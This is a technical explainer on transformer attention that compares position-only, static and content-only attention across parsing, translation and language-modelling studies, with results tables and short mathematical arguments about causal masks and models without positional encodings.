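On Wikipedia, the ordinary transformer has a perplexity of about 16, meaning its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. MixiT's perplexity is about 42. Dong and colleagues at one point describe MixiT's perplexity as close to the ordinary transformer's, which seems inconsistent with these figures. Frozen-QK's perplexity is close to the ordinary transformer's, at least on the web pages. Frozen-QK trained 24% faster, and MixiT trained 32% faster.

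MixiT's attention patterns are both static and random, and each property hurts it here. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, show that choosing the static patterns better helps. Halfway through training a language model, they picked the quarter of its heads whose attention varied least between inputs and fixed each to its own average pattern. Perplexity rose by only 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Random patterns did worse than these averages at every stage of training and every proportion of heads they tried.

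The small losses show that models can still perform retrieval with a quarter of their heads static. They don't show how well MixiT would do with learned patterns in every head, because these models kept ordinary attention in the other three quarters. Li and colleagues trained the smaller model further on sequences with eight key-value pairs, then tested it on sequences of the same length with 64 pairs. The version with fixed heads scored 54.4%, compared with less than 30% for ordinary attention. Fixing the heads only after a model had learned the retrieval task did not help as consistently.

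## How much do language tasks lose when attention sees only positions?

MixiT's attention patterns were random, and the language models with static heads kept ordinary attention in the other three quarters of their heads, so neither result shows what a language system loses when all its attention scores can be trained but depend only on position. Several groups have built systems closer to that description, and their losses range from almost nothing in parsing to a doubling of perplexity in language modelling. Later work, with better measures of translation quality and larger language models, found larger losses than the early results, which had made content-based scores look nearly dispensable.

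### A parser with position-only scores

Kitaev and Klein's 2018 parser has eight layers with eight heads each. When they trained it with position-only scores in every layer, F1 on hand-parsed newspaper sentences fell from 92.67 to 92.40. This was still slightly higher than the 92.24 reached by an earlier parser that used a recurrent network with the same search procedure.

They had expected position-only attention to do reasonably well, since it generalizes a convolutional network, but they found it strange that content-based scores helped so little. One reason may be that other parts of the system contributed much of the accuracy. A separate program tagged each word with its part of speech, and an exact search found the highest-scoring tree after the network had scored the possible phrases.

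Kitaev and Klein instead suspected that mixing position and content in one vector lets one signal dominate the other. They tested this with the factored parser described earlier, which separates the two signals in the input and splits every matrix to match. They also trained a parser with each of these changes alone.

| Version | Input | Matrices | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Sum | Full | 92.67 |
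| Concatenation control | Separate halves | Full | 92.60 |
| Block-sparsity control | Sum | Split | 92.63 |
| Factored | Separate halves | Split | 93.15 |

The parser improved only when content and position entered the model separately and stayed separate. Separate inputs alone were not enough. In the concatenation control, full matrices could mix the two signals again in the first layer, and the model did no better than the original. The block-sparsity control tested whether the gain came from having fewer parameters, since splitting the matrices cuts the number roughly in half, which might help a parser that was too large for its data. When each half of the vector contained both signals, the smaller model didn't improve either.

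The controls suggest that content-based scores can contribute more than 0.27, since the best parser that used them beat the position-only one by 0.75. But the controls don't show that the scores themselves made the difference, because the factored parser also splits the values and the feed-forward layers.

### Fixing the heads of a translation encoder

The next tests were in machine translation. A translation model of this period has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time. Both use self-attention, which moves information within a single sentence. The decoder also uses cross-attention, which lets each position in the translation take information from the source sentence.

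Raganato and colleagues changed only the encoder, giving seven of its eight heads hand-set patterns, such as attending to the previous token. They also trained a version in which the eighth head always attends to the last token, making the encoder's attention entirely static. The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder layers and six decoder layers.

| Translation | Sentence pairs | All heads learned | Seven fixed | All eight fixed |
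|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 24.64 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.56 |
| English to German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 | – |
| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | – |
| German to English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | – |
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 31.45 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 28.97 |
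| Korean to English | 90,000 | 6.67 | 8.43 | – |

The encoders with fixed attention patterns lost at most 0.6 BLEU when trained on millions of sentence pairs, but gained between 1.2 and 3.0 BLEU when trained on 160,000 pairs or fewer. This is consistent with the idea that a suitable restriction reduces the amount of training data a model needs. However, part of that reduction depends on earlier training, because the designers took the patterns from studies of models that had already learned to translate.

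The gain may also depend on a weak baseline. In 2023 another group trained an ordinary transformer with smaller feed-forward layers on the same small German-to-English dataset. It scored 35.0 BLEU on the same 6,750 test sentences, compared with 30.86 for the earlier baseline. Hard-coded attention of a different design scored 0.7 BLEU below the stronger baseline.

Ablating the eighth head gave a different result from training without it. When Raganato and colleagues switched off this learned head in a trained model, the German and English scores fell by 0.58 and 0.78. But a model trained without any learned encoder head did as well as one trained with it.

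How well the encoder works with less learned attention depends on the decoder, which kept ordinary attention throughout. With a one-layer decoder, fixing seven encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.29 for translation into German and 0.70 into English. Switching off the learned head in those models lowered BLEU by 2.22 and 4.05, respectively.

The researchers also tested words with several meanings, such as a German noun with two English translations. On one test, the ordinary model ranked the right sense higher in 83.1% of cases, and the model with seven fixed heads and one learned head did so in 83.4%. Switching off the learned head lowered this to 81.6%. They conclude that this head specializes in meaning. That describes how the trained model works, but they did not run the test on the encoder trained with eight fixed heads, which might have learned to distinguish the senses another way.

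### Why cross-attention is harder to fix

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) extended the restriction to the decoder. Each self-attention head weights positions by a narrow bell curve centred on the current position or a neighbouring one. A head centred on the current token gives it a weight of 0.40, its neighbours 0.24 each and the tokens two positions away 0.05 each. Half the encoder heads are centred on the previous token and half on the next, while the decoder heads are centred on the previous and current tokens.

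For cross-attention, the centre has to be a position in the source sentence, which You et al. estimated from the average length ratio of the two languages. If source sentences are usually 10% longer than their translations, attention from position 10 in the translation is centred around position 11 in the source. They also tried a model with fixed self-attention and a single learned cross-attention head, in the last decoder layer.

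| Translation from English | All learned | Self-attention fixed | Cross-attention fixed too | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, small dataset | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| German, large dataset | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Fixing all self-attention changed the score by about a point or less. Fixing cross-attention as well lowered it by 5 to 10 points, and one learned head recovered much of the loss.

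On Romanian translation, removing self-attention entirely lowered the score by 6.0 BLEU, to 27.0. Fixed attention windows recovered 5.9 of those points. The choice of windows also matters. On the small German dataset, the score fell from 30.3 to 28.1 when all the heads in the lowest and highest encoder layers attended to the left.

The feed-forward layers seem to compensate for the fixed self-attention. In models with four encoder and four decoder layers, removing the feed-forward layers lowered BLEU by 1.8 for the ordinary transformer and by 3.2 for the one with fixed self-attention.

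Two English sentences and their German translations show why cross-attention is different. When "She has read the book" becomes "Sie hat das Buch gelesen", the fifth German word translates the third English word. When "She has a red car" becomes "Sie hat ein rotes Auto", it translates the fifth. All four sentences have five words, so no rule based only on positions and lengths can find the right source word in both cases.

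A static model that collected the whole source sentence and used its MLPs to choose the next word would face an obstacle, because the encoder finishes before the decoder produces any output. The source representations therefore can't depend on what remains to be translated. A causal mask creates the same obstacle for key lookup when the query comes last.

You and colleagues also tested for errors that BLEU scores might not reflect by measuring how often each model preferred a correct German translation to one with a planted error. For subject-verb agreement, accuracy was 87.5% with ordinary attention, 85.8% with fixed self-attention and 82.5% with all attention fixed, and the gap widened with the distance between the two words. Raganato and colleagues found no such gap with a six-layer decoder, perhaps because the decoder's self-attention was still learned and their encoder had heads that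 covered the wider context.

Accuracy fell more on negation when the planted error was a missing "kein" ("no" or "not a"), from 91.4% to 88.3% with fixed self-attention and to 79.9% with everything fixed. When the error was an extra "kein", accuracy rose from 94.8% to 98.7% in the fully fixed model. You et al. do not explain this, but it would happen if the model tended to omit the word regardless of the source sentence.

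### What BLEU missed

BLEU counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, so it can rate a garbled translation as highly as a good one that is worded differently from the reference. In *Bridging the Gap Between Position-Based and Content-Based Self-Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, Schmidt and Di Gangi (2023) therefore also used COMET, a learned measure that agrees better with human judgement. Their results alter the conclusions from 2020.

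They rebuilt the hard-coded Gaussian model and compared it with several models that learn position-only patterns. One learns a table of weights directly. Another computes scores from queries and keys made from absolute position encodings, like the position-only models in the algorithmic experiments. A third combines the query's absolute position with a learned vector for its distance from the key. All of them replace self-attention in both the encoder and decoder of an English-to-German translation model and keep ordinary cross-attention.

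| Self-attention | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.3 | 47.6 |
| Hard-coded Gaussian | 25.3 | 39.5 |
| Learned, absolute positions | 25.4 | 42.6 |
| Learned table | 25.3 | 44.3 |
| Learned, absolute position and distance | 25.3 | 45.1 |

The four static models have nearly the same BLEU scores, but their COMET scores differ by up to 5.6 points. More than tripling the size of the ordinary transformer raised its COMET score by 2.8 points. The loss from learned position-only attention is about as large as that gain or somewhat larger, and the loss from hard-coded attention is nearly three times as large as the gain.

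In one example of what went wrong, the Gaussian model left "Focus on the" in English when translating the headline "Haigerloch: Focus on the Abendmahlskirche" into German, while the model with a learned table translated the phrase. Both outputs received a BLEU score of 15.2, but the COMET score was −15.0 for the Gaussian model and 72.3 for the learned-table model.

Schmidt and Di Gangi recovered the loss by adding a gate. For each position, the model computes a vector from the token there and multiplies the head's output by it, entry by entry. With the gate, the version that uses distances scored 26.6 BLEU and 48.6 COMET, slightly higher than the ordinary transformer's scores.

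The gate leaves the scores position-only, but it lets content influence how much each token contributes. Leaving out a normalization step, the contribution of token m to position n is approximately

αₙₘ · gₙ · σ(1.702 vₘ) · vₘ

for each entry of the vector. Here αₙₘ is the position-only attention weight, gₙ is the gate, vₘ is the value and σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. The middle two factors act like an additional weight that depends on both tokens.

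This weight is less flexible than ordinary attention. If we compare the contributions of tokens 3 and 7 to the same position, gₙ cancels out, so the receiving token can't favour one over the other within any single entry. It can only turn that entry up or down for all of them. (It can still favour some entries over others, and so some kinds of content.)

The gated model's success is therefore weak evidence that translation doesn't need content to guide the mixing. The comparison with the ordinary transformer is also uneven, because adding a gate raises that model's scores too, to 26.6 BLEU and 49.6 COMET. When both models have gates, the one with position-only self-attention scores 1.0 COMET lower. Schmidt and Di Gangi trained each model once, so a difference of this size may be partly chance.

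They also placed the gated position-only attention in different parts of the model, which gives the most direct comparison between encoder, decoder and cross-attention.

| Where attention is position-only | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 26.3 | 47.6 |
| Encoder | 26.4 | 48.1 |
| Decoder self-attention | 26.1 | 47.2 |
| Encoder and decoder self-attention | 26.6 | 48.6 |
| Cross-attention | 24.6 | 43.8 |
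| Everywhere | 24.9 | 43.5 |

The restriction reduces translation quality least in the encoder, slightly more in the decoder's self-attention, and clearly more in cross-attention. This confirms the order that You and colleagues found, although learning and gating make the loss smaller. On the same large German dataset, making all attention static lowered their score by 5.1 BLEU, compared with 1.4 here. Schmidt and Di Gangi suggest that cross-attention does worse partly because the gate can't choose between source tokens.

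### Learned tables and the Dense Synthesizer

Tay and colleagues tested static attention on a wider range of tasks in 2020. Their main static model, the Random Synthesizer, learns a table of scores for each head, as described earlier. They also tried a Dense Synthesizer, which is easy to mistake for a position-only model because it never compares two tokens. At position i it computes

scoresᵢ = W₂ · ReLU(W₁xᵢ)

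where xᵢ is the vector at that position. The result is a list of N scores, one for each position in the sequence. The tokens at those positions play no part in it.

But xᵢ contains the content of the querying token, which affects which positions get high scores. For example, "the" at position 6 may produce a high score for position 5, and replacing it with "a" may produce a high score for position 2 instead. Of the four terms in an ordinary attention score, the Dense Synthesizer has the content–position and position–position terms in the first layer, but lacks the two that involve the key's content. Its attention weights can change from one input to the next, so it isn't static either.

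The table compares both models, which replace only self-attention, with an ordinary transformer. Tay and colleagues report that they couldn't replace cross-attention with simpler variants in most cases, which agrees with the translation studies.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Learned table | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | BLEU | 41.57 | 41.12 | 41.39 |
| Language modelling | Perplexity (lower is better) | 38.21 | 40.60 | 40.88 |
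| Summarizing news | ROUGE-L | 35.77 | 33.10 | 33.70 |
| Dialogue | ROUGE-L | 13.38 | 15.00 | 15.22 |
| GLUE | Average score | 83.5 | 75.1 | 72.0 |
| SuperGLUE | Average score | 70.3 | 61.1 | 58.5 |

ROUGE-L measures overlap with a text written by a person. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of English comprehension tests.

Translation lost less than half a point, and dialogue improved on most measures. Summarization lost about two to three points. Summaries often depend on particular names and facts that can appear anywhere in an article. Tay and colleagues suspect that summarization needs attention scores computed from pairs of tokens.

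Learning the table mattered a lot for both language modelling and translation. With a frozen random table, perplexity rose to 50.52 and the French translation score fell to 38.31. The language modelling table started from random numbers, but after training it showed a local window similar to the ordinary model's.

Access to the querying token's content helped the Dense version little. It did slightly better than the table on translation and summarization, but worse on both collections of comprehension tests.

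### Comparing two sentences

Many GLUE tests involve two sentences, for example deciding whether the first implies the second. The model receives them joined together, so its encoder's self-attention must also act as cross-attention between them. Tay and colleagues give this as the main reason for the low scores.

A fixed table of attention scores is badly suited to linking a word in the second sentence to a related word in the first, because the distance between them varies. The position where the second sentence starts also depends on the length of the first.

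| Test | Input | Ordinary | Learned table | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST) | One sentence | 92.2 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | One sentence | 53.1 | 41.2 | 18.9 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | Pair | 91.2 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | Pair | 91.7 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Implication (MNLI) | Pair | 84.7 | 77.6 | 77.4 |
| Similarity in meaning (STS-B) | Pair | 89.1 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
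| Implication, small dataset (RTE) | Pair | 76.9 | 59.2 | 57.4 |

The sentiment task fits the explanation well. It loses only one point, much as MixiT lost nothing on Yelp reviews. Similarity in meaning loses 15 points. The smaller implication test loses 18, which leaves the learned table not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

Two rows fit this pattern less well. The score for duplicate questions drops only 2 points even though the task compares a pair, perhaps because a model can often tell from the combined words whether two questions are about the same thing. Judging grammaticality involves only one sentence, but the score drops 12 points with the learned table and 34 with the Dense version. Grammaticality often depends on the relation between two particular words, such as a subject and its verb, which can be any distance apart. The largest losses seem to be on tests that require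 comparing particular words whose positions vary, whether or not the words are in the same sentence.

Position-only attention may still be able to handle these tests despite the losses. The encoder has no causal mask, so it could in principle use the broadcast lookup described earlier, but this takes a lot of resources when every word in one sentence has to search the other. The results show only that models with these tables, trained in this way, didn't learn a good substitute.

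### Language models with static attention

A modern language model usually has a single stack of layers and no separate cross-attention. When it translates, the source sentence and the translation are in one sequence, and self-attention has to connect them. Restricting self-attention to positions, which caused little loss in a translation model with cross-attention, could therefore cause a large loss here.

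Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, tested position-only attention with models of about 500 million parameters and 24 layers, trained on up to 15 billion tokens. They gave each position a fixed random vector and ran these vectors through the model's own layers alongside the real text. In every layer, the queries and keys come from the random vectors and the values from the text. Each random vector works as an encoding of its position, so the scores depend only on position. Unlike MixiT, this variant learns its query and key matrices.

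A second version replaces the random vectors with the first 2,048 tokens of a web dataset. The model then applies the attention weights for that one text to every other text.

| Attention | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 | 22.9% | 51.9% |
| Static, from random vectors | 84.8 | 1.3% | 48.0% |
| Static, from a fixed text | 79.1 | 1.4% | 50.0% |
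| No mixing between positions | 993.5 | 0.0% | 40.0% |

Static attention more than doubled the perplexity on Wikipedia text compared with ordinary attention. Measured in log perplexity, though, static attention from random vectors still achieved about three quarters of the improvement that ordinary attention brings over no attention.

LAMBADA shows more clearly what the two static models lack. The task is to predict the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that people can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. Both models almost always failed.

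Xue and colleagues note that the static models keep more than 92% of the ordinary model's average accuracy on seven comprehension tests. That figure makes the loss look smaller because guessing alone scores 39.9%. The model with random vectors keeps about two thirds of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, and the model with a fixed text keeps about five sixths.

Tay and colleagues' learned table raised perplexity by only 6%. The increase was probably smaller than Xue and colleagues' mainly because of the text. Tay and colleagues used a dataset of separate sentences, which gives the model little earlier material to look up, whereas Xue and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. In a single sentence, a local window covers much of the useful context. In a long document, a name from several paragraphs earlier may be the best clue to the next word, and its position is different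 every time. Xue and colleagues' perplexity ratio is not far below the 2.6 that Dong and colleagues found for MixiT's random patterns, though the two studies used different models and training data.

Most of the loss disappears when some layers keep ordinary attention. With static attention from random vectors in every other layer, perplexity was 39.3 and LAMBADA accuracy was 22.0%, both close to the ordinary model's results. Perplexity stayed around 40 even when only six of the 24 layers used ordinary attention.

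When only the last layer used ordinary attention, perplexity remained comparable, but LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero. This is a little surprising, because an induction head needs content-based scores only for its second step, and the last layer could supply them. Either the model didn't learn to form an induction head this way, or the LAMBADA passages require more than finding and copying a word.

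When Xue and colleagues removed the static layers from the trained alternating model, perplexity rose above 10,000. The model had therefore come to rely on those layers, but they may not have been necessary, since a model trained from the start with only the twelve ordinary layers might have done well.

Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison with individual heads. Giving static attention patterns to half the heads of their smaller model, rather than a quarter, raised perplexity by 2.5%. Removing the same heads instead and training on the same amount of text raised it by 3.0%. So a static pattern is better than nothing, but the loss is small mostly because the other heads can replace most of what these heads did. When they chose the heads at random, with the same number in each layer, fixing their patterns raised perplexity by 3.6%.

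The heads that changed least between inputs were mostly in the earlier layers and spread their attention widely. They put 19% of their attention on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. This makes them quite unlike the previous-token heads that mattered most in translation encoders. The selection method may partly explain the wide spread, since a head with widely spread attention has less room to vary.

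The damage also depends on when the heads are fixed. Fixing a quarter of them made results about 0.7% worse when it happened between 25% and 60% of the way through training, 0.9% worse at 75%, and 8.2% worse after training had ended. Further training can therefore repair most of the damage from losing content-based scores in these heads.

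## What can a transformer do when its attention scores see only content?

Static attention did worst on tasks that require finding a particular token wherever it appears. Content-only attention is well suited to that search, but it has no direct way to use word order. Without positional encodings or a mask, a transformer can't tell a sentence from the same words in any other order. Causal masks and layers that attend only to nearby tokens provide information about order indirectly, and several recent large models rely on this to omit positional encodings from some or all of their layers.

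### Why order disappears without a mask

Take one attention layer whose input X has a row for each token and no positional encodings. Let Π be a matrix that puts the rows in a different order. The scores for the reordered input are

(ΠXQ)(ΠXK)ᵀ = Π · XQ(XK)ᵀ · Πᵀ

These are the old scores with their rows and columns in the new order. Softmax handles each row separately and doesn't depend on the order of the entries, so the attention weights A become ΠAΠᵀ. The output is then

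ΠAΠᵀ · ΠXV = Π · AXV

because ΠᵀΠ is the identity matrix. The MLP and the residual stream treat each row on its own. Reordering a layer's input therefore only reorders its output, and the same holds for any stack of such layers. This property is permutation equivariance.

Such a model computes the same vector for each word in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". If a classifier averages the three vectors, or reads only the one at "bites", it must give both sentences the same answer. According to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), these models recognize only permutation-invariant languages, which are formal languages that contain a string only if they also contain all its reorderings.

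Softmax averages also don't reflect how many tokens there are. The lists 1, 2 and 1, 1, 2, 2 contain the same numbers in the same proportions, so the model computes the same vector for every 1 in both. It can therefore return the average of a list but not the sum.

### Finding a token by its content

Key lookup is easy for content-only attention if each key and its value occupy the same position. With the pairs A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2 and the query C, a single head can give the pair C 6 a high score and return the 6, wherever the pair appears in the sequence. Position-only attention needed two layers and an MLP for the same example.

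*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) measures the advantage of content-based scores on a lookup task with 2ᵐ possible queries. One head with these scores solves the task using vectors of m + 2 numbers (12 numbers for 1,024 queries), with no MLP and no positional encoding. Uniform attention, which weights all tokens equally, needs vectors whose length grows exponentially with m because, like a position-only model under a causal mask, it has to carry the answers to all possible queries.

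The advantage disappears when keys and values are separate tokens. The sequences A 4 B 3 A and A 3 B 4 A both end with a query for A, and the right answers are 4 and 3. But the sequences differ only in the order of the tokens before the query, so an unmasked model without position encodings returns the same output at the query for both. It can find the earlier A by its content, but it can't identify which value comes right after it.

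### How a causal mask lets position back in

A causal mask breaks the symmetry between positions because each position attends to a different number of tokens. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a transformer with a causal mask and no positional encodings can recover each token's position in its first layer.

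The construction uses a head whose keys are all identical, so each query gives every token the same score. The value is 1 for a special token at the start of the sequence and 0 for every other token. Position t can attend to t tokens and gives each a weight of 1/t, so the head outputs 1/t. This output encodes position even though the head's scores depend on neither position nor content. The outputs at the first four positions are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which an MLP can convert to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

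Later layers can use that output in their scores. If position t has the query (1, −t) and position i has the key (i, 1), their dot product is i − t, which falls by 1 for each step i moves back from t. Kazemnejad and colleagues use this construction to prove that every layer after the first can add a distance term to its content scores.

If the MLP also writes i² at each position, a head can fetch the token three places back. With the query (2(t − 3), −1) and the key (i, i²), the score is 2(t − 3)i − i², which is largest at i = t − 3. At position 8, the scores for positions 4, 5 and 6 are 24, 25 and 24, and larger query and key weights can widen the gap. A decoder without positional encodings is therefore not strictly content-only, even though its score formula has no explicit position term.

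The start token matters here. Without one, a sequence such as a a a a has identical rows, and any weighted average of identical rows is the same, so no layer can tell the positions apart. (Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the instructions at the beginning of a prompt can often play the part of the start token.)

When the tokens differ, a masked transformer can pick up their order without a start token, but it needs more than one layer. *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single masked layer without position encodings reduces everything before the current token to a list of token frequencies. It therefore gives the same output at "man" for "dog bites man" and "bites dog man". But after that layer, the vector at "bites" mixes "dog" and "bites" in the first sentence and contains only "bites" in the second, so a second layer can distinguish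 the two sentences.

The signal from the start token also weakens as the sequence gets longer. The outputs at positions 10 and 11 differ by about 0.009, while those at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by about 0.000001. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the values of 1/t at neighbouring positions begin to round to the same number before position 200.

The mask affects the value path as well. Suppose every head in a stack attends evenly to everything it is allowed to see. Token 1 then contributes to every later position, and those positions pass its content on again in the next layer, while a token near the end has few such routes. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates that in a long sequence with H layers and no residual stream, a token at a fraction x of the way through has an influence on the last position of

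(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

where 1 is an even share. With two layers, a token 1% of the way through has 4.6 times its even share, and a token halfway through has 0.69 times. The residual stream adds a large direct contribution from the last token itself, which leaves the middle of the text with the least influence.

Chowdhury found this U shape in an untrained 24-layer language model, and it was nearly identical with and without rotary encodings. At random initialization, queries and keys are unrelated, so rotating them changes nothing on average. The match therefore doesn't show that encodings are unimportant after training. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about the attention weights, that an encoding that favours recent tokens shifts influence towards the end of the text, countering the mask's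 bias towards the start.

### Decoders trained without positional encodings

Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained such decoders. They compared no position encoding with four alternatives: sinusoids, rotary encoding, T5's learned distance terms, and ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to distance. The models had about 107 million parameters and learned ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity. On most tasks, training examples had lengths of up to 20 and test examples had lengths of up to 40.

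All the models did almost perfectly on most tasks at the lengths seen in training. On longer inputs, the decoder without position encodings ranked first overall, matching or beating T5's method. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and rotary and sinusoidal encodings did poorly. These rankings are averages over the tasks, so they show which methods tended to do better, but not by how much.

The trained decoders also seem to have used position. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the decoders' attention weights with those of the other models, pairing the most similar heads in each layer. The closest match was the model with T5's method, which includes an explicit term for distance in the scores. Similar weights don't prove that the mechanism is the same, but they suggest that the decoders learned to use the positional information available through the mask.

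Tests on larger language models supported only part of this result. In a follow-up using models with about a billion parameters and training sequences of 1,024 tokens, versions with rotary encoding, ALiBi and no encoding had similar perplexity at lengths seen in training. Beyond those lengths, the rotary version performed very poorly. The version without encoding continued to perform well up to almost twice the training length, after which ALiBi was more stable. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports similar results for a model without position encoding that had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. This model handled long texts better than its rotary counterpart, but its perplexity still rose past the training length.

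Later work found a drawback to leaving positional encodings out from the start. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), a transformer with rotary encoding had a lower loss than one without encodings throughout training on 16 billion tokens of web text. Both can in principle express the same positional patterns, so the paper examines how these patterns develop during training. It proves a limit on how fast positional preferences can develop without encodings, and finds that heads that attend to the current token or a nearby one develop more slowly without them. It proposes training with encodings and removing them afterwards.

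This may conflict less than it seems to with the similar perplexities from 2023, because those models were trained on code and a small difference in loss is easy to overlook. The advantage on short algorithmic tasks has not carried over to ordinary language modelling, where a decoder without position encodings appears to learn somewhat more slowly.

### Layers without encodings in recent large models

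As a compromise, developers of large models drop position encodings only in layers where other layers can supply information about token order. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the recent trend has been to use rotary encoding in local layers, which attend only to nearby tokens, and no encoding in global layers, which attend to the whole text.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 goes further and has no positional encodings in any layer. Raschka believes it is the first frontier model without them. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, count 93 layers, of which 24 use global attention. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a fixed-size memory, updates it at each token and lets older contents fade. The memory's contents therefore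 depend on the order of the tokens, and the global layers receive that information through the residual stream.

The design comes from an earlier model, Kimi Linear, whose developers left position entirely to the KDA layers, partly because this simplifies training on long texts. They reported that Kimi Linear did better than a model trained with the same recipe but with global attention in every layer. The two models also differ in layer type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encodings. Nor does the roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency reported for Kimi K3 over its predecessor, which reflects combined changes to architecture, data and training.

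*Chimera* (2026) applies the design to image generation, with three KDA layers for every global one and no positional encodings in either. Its stated reason is that attention without positional terms simply matches content, while encodings add positional biases to that matching. The global layers have no causal mask, so by the proof above they can't provide any order themselves. Information about where each part of the image belongs has to come from other parts of the network, presumably the KDA layers.

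*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how information about position reaches the global layers. (NoPE stands for "no positional encoding".) Suppose a local layer averages the last 64 tokens. Its outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 tokens, so they are very similar. Outputs 32 places apart share half their tokens, and those at least 64 places apart share none. A global layer that averages all earlier tokens also gives nearby positions similar outputs, but in a long text it does the same for distant ones.

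The table shows the expected similarity of two outputs, from 0 to 1, if attention is even and the tokens' values are unrelated.

| Distance between positions | 1 | 10 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local average of 64 tokens | 0.984 | 0.844 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Global average, at position 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| Global average, at position 8,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 |

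As the text grows, the global signal nearly vanishes, but the local one doesn't weaken. A later global layer can learn query and key matrices that give similar vectors higher scores, which makes it attend more to recent tokens.

Dawes and colleagues found this preference in the scores of the global layers in trained models with 350 million parameters. It was weak at random initialization and developed early in training. They also cite a 2025 study in which a simple classifier could read a token's absolute position from the internal vectors of models with only global layers, but not from those of models that also had local layers. The mixed models therefore seem to represent how far back a token is rather than its place in the text.

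The effect of window size fits this account. Among windows from 64 to 4,096 tokens, smaller ones gave lower loss, even though larger ones used more computation. When the local layers had no encodings either, training collapsed with the larger windows. Dawes and colleagues call the evidence on loss preliminary.

*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) also reports higher scores when attention without position encodings is paired with local attention. At 376 million parameters, the model that paired it with sliding-window attention averaged 16.3 over 16 test scores, compared with 14.0 for the model that paired it with rotary attention. At 776 million parameters, the averages were 19.2 and 18.2.

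The scores in these global layers formally depend only on content, since they compare two vectors and add nothing for position. But the vectors already contain some information about their neighbours. The success of such models therefore shows that these layers do not need explicit positional encodings, but not that language models can do without positional information.

### Keeping position out of the scores altogether

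A strictly content-only model computes the queries and keys of every layer from the original token embeddings. The values come from the running vectors, which may include positional encodings, so position can affect the information a head moves but not its scores. A causal mask would still change the attention weights by limiting which tokens are available, so the cleanest version has no mask.

This model can find a token and read off its position. Suppose B is at position 5 in a list of eight tokens, and a head gives B a score of 10 and everything else a score of 0. B then gets a weight of 0.9997, so the head returns almost exactly B's position vector. If a second head does the same for A, an MLP can compute the distance between the two letters.

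If B appears at positions 2 and 6 and the values are plain position numbers, the head returns their average, 4, even though B isn't there. One-hot encodings avoid this because the result has 0.5 in entries 2 and 6, which shows both positions.

No head in this model can always attend to the token three places back. If two tokens trade places, each keeps its attention weight, so a head that attended to the right token before the swap attends to the wrong one afterwards. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* expresses the same limit for heads without positional encodings in terms of rank. The positional part of the scores has r² degrees of freedom, where r is the number of independent position vectors. Without encodings, r is 1 and the positional part is the same for every pair of positions, so it can't make one pair score higher than another.

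The model as a whole can still find the letter at position 5 indirectly. If the tokens are letters from a to e, five heads can each find every occurrence of one letter and return its positions. If a letter is absent, its head's attention weight has to go to a start token. The MLP at position 8 then checks which of the five results includes position 5. The broadcast lookup in position-only attention similarly uses more width in place of a direct lookup.

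The number of bits the heads must deliver for this detour has a similar lower bound. Suppose n data tokens come before n question marks, and the model must output at each question mark the token n places before it. All the question marks have the same embedding, so without a mask every head computes the same attention weights for each of them and delivers the same vector to each. The question marks differ only in their own positions, so the vectors from all the heads must together contain the whole list. The heads must therefore deliver at least as many bits as the list contains, as in position-only key lookup under a causal mask. An ordinary positional head has no such limit, because it can attend to a different token from each question mark.

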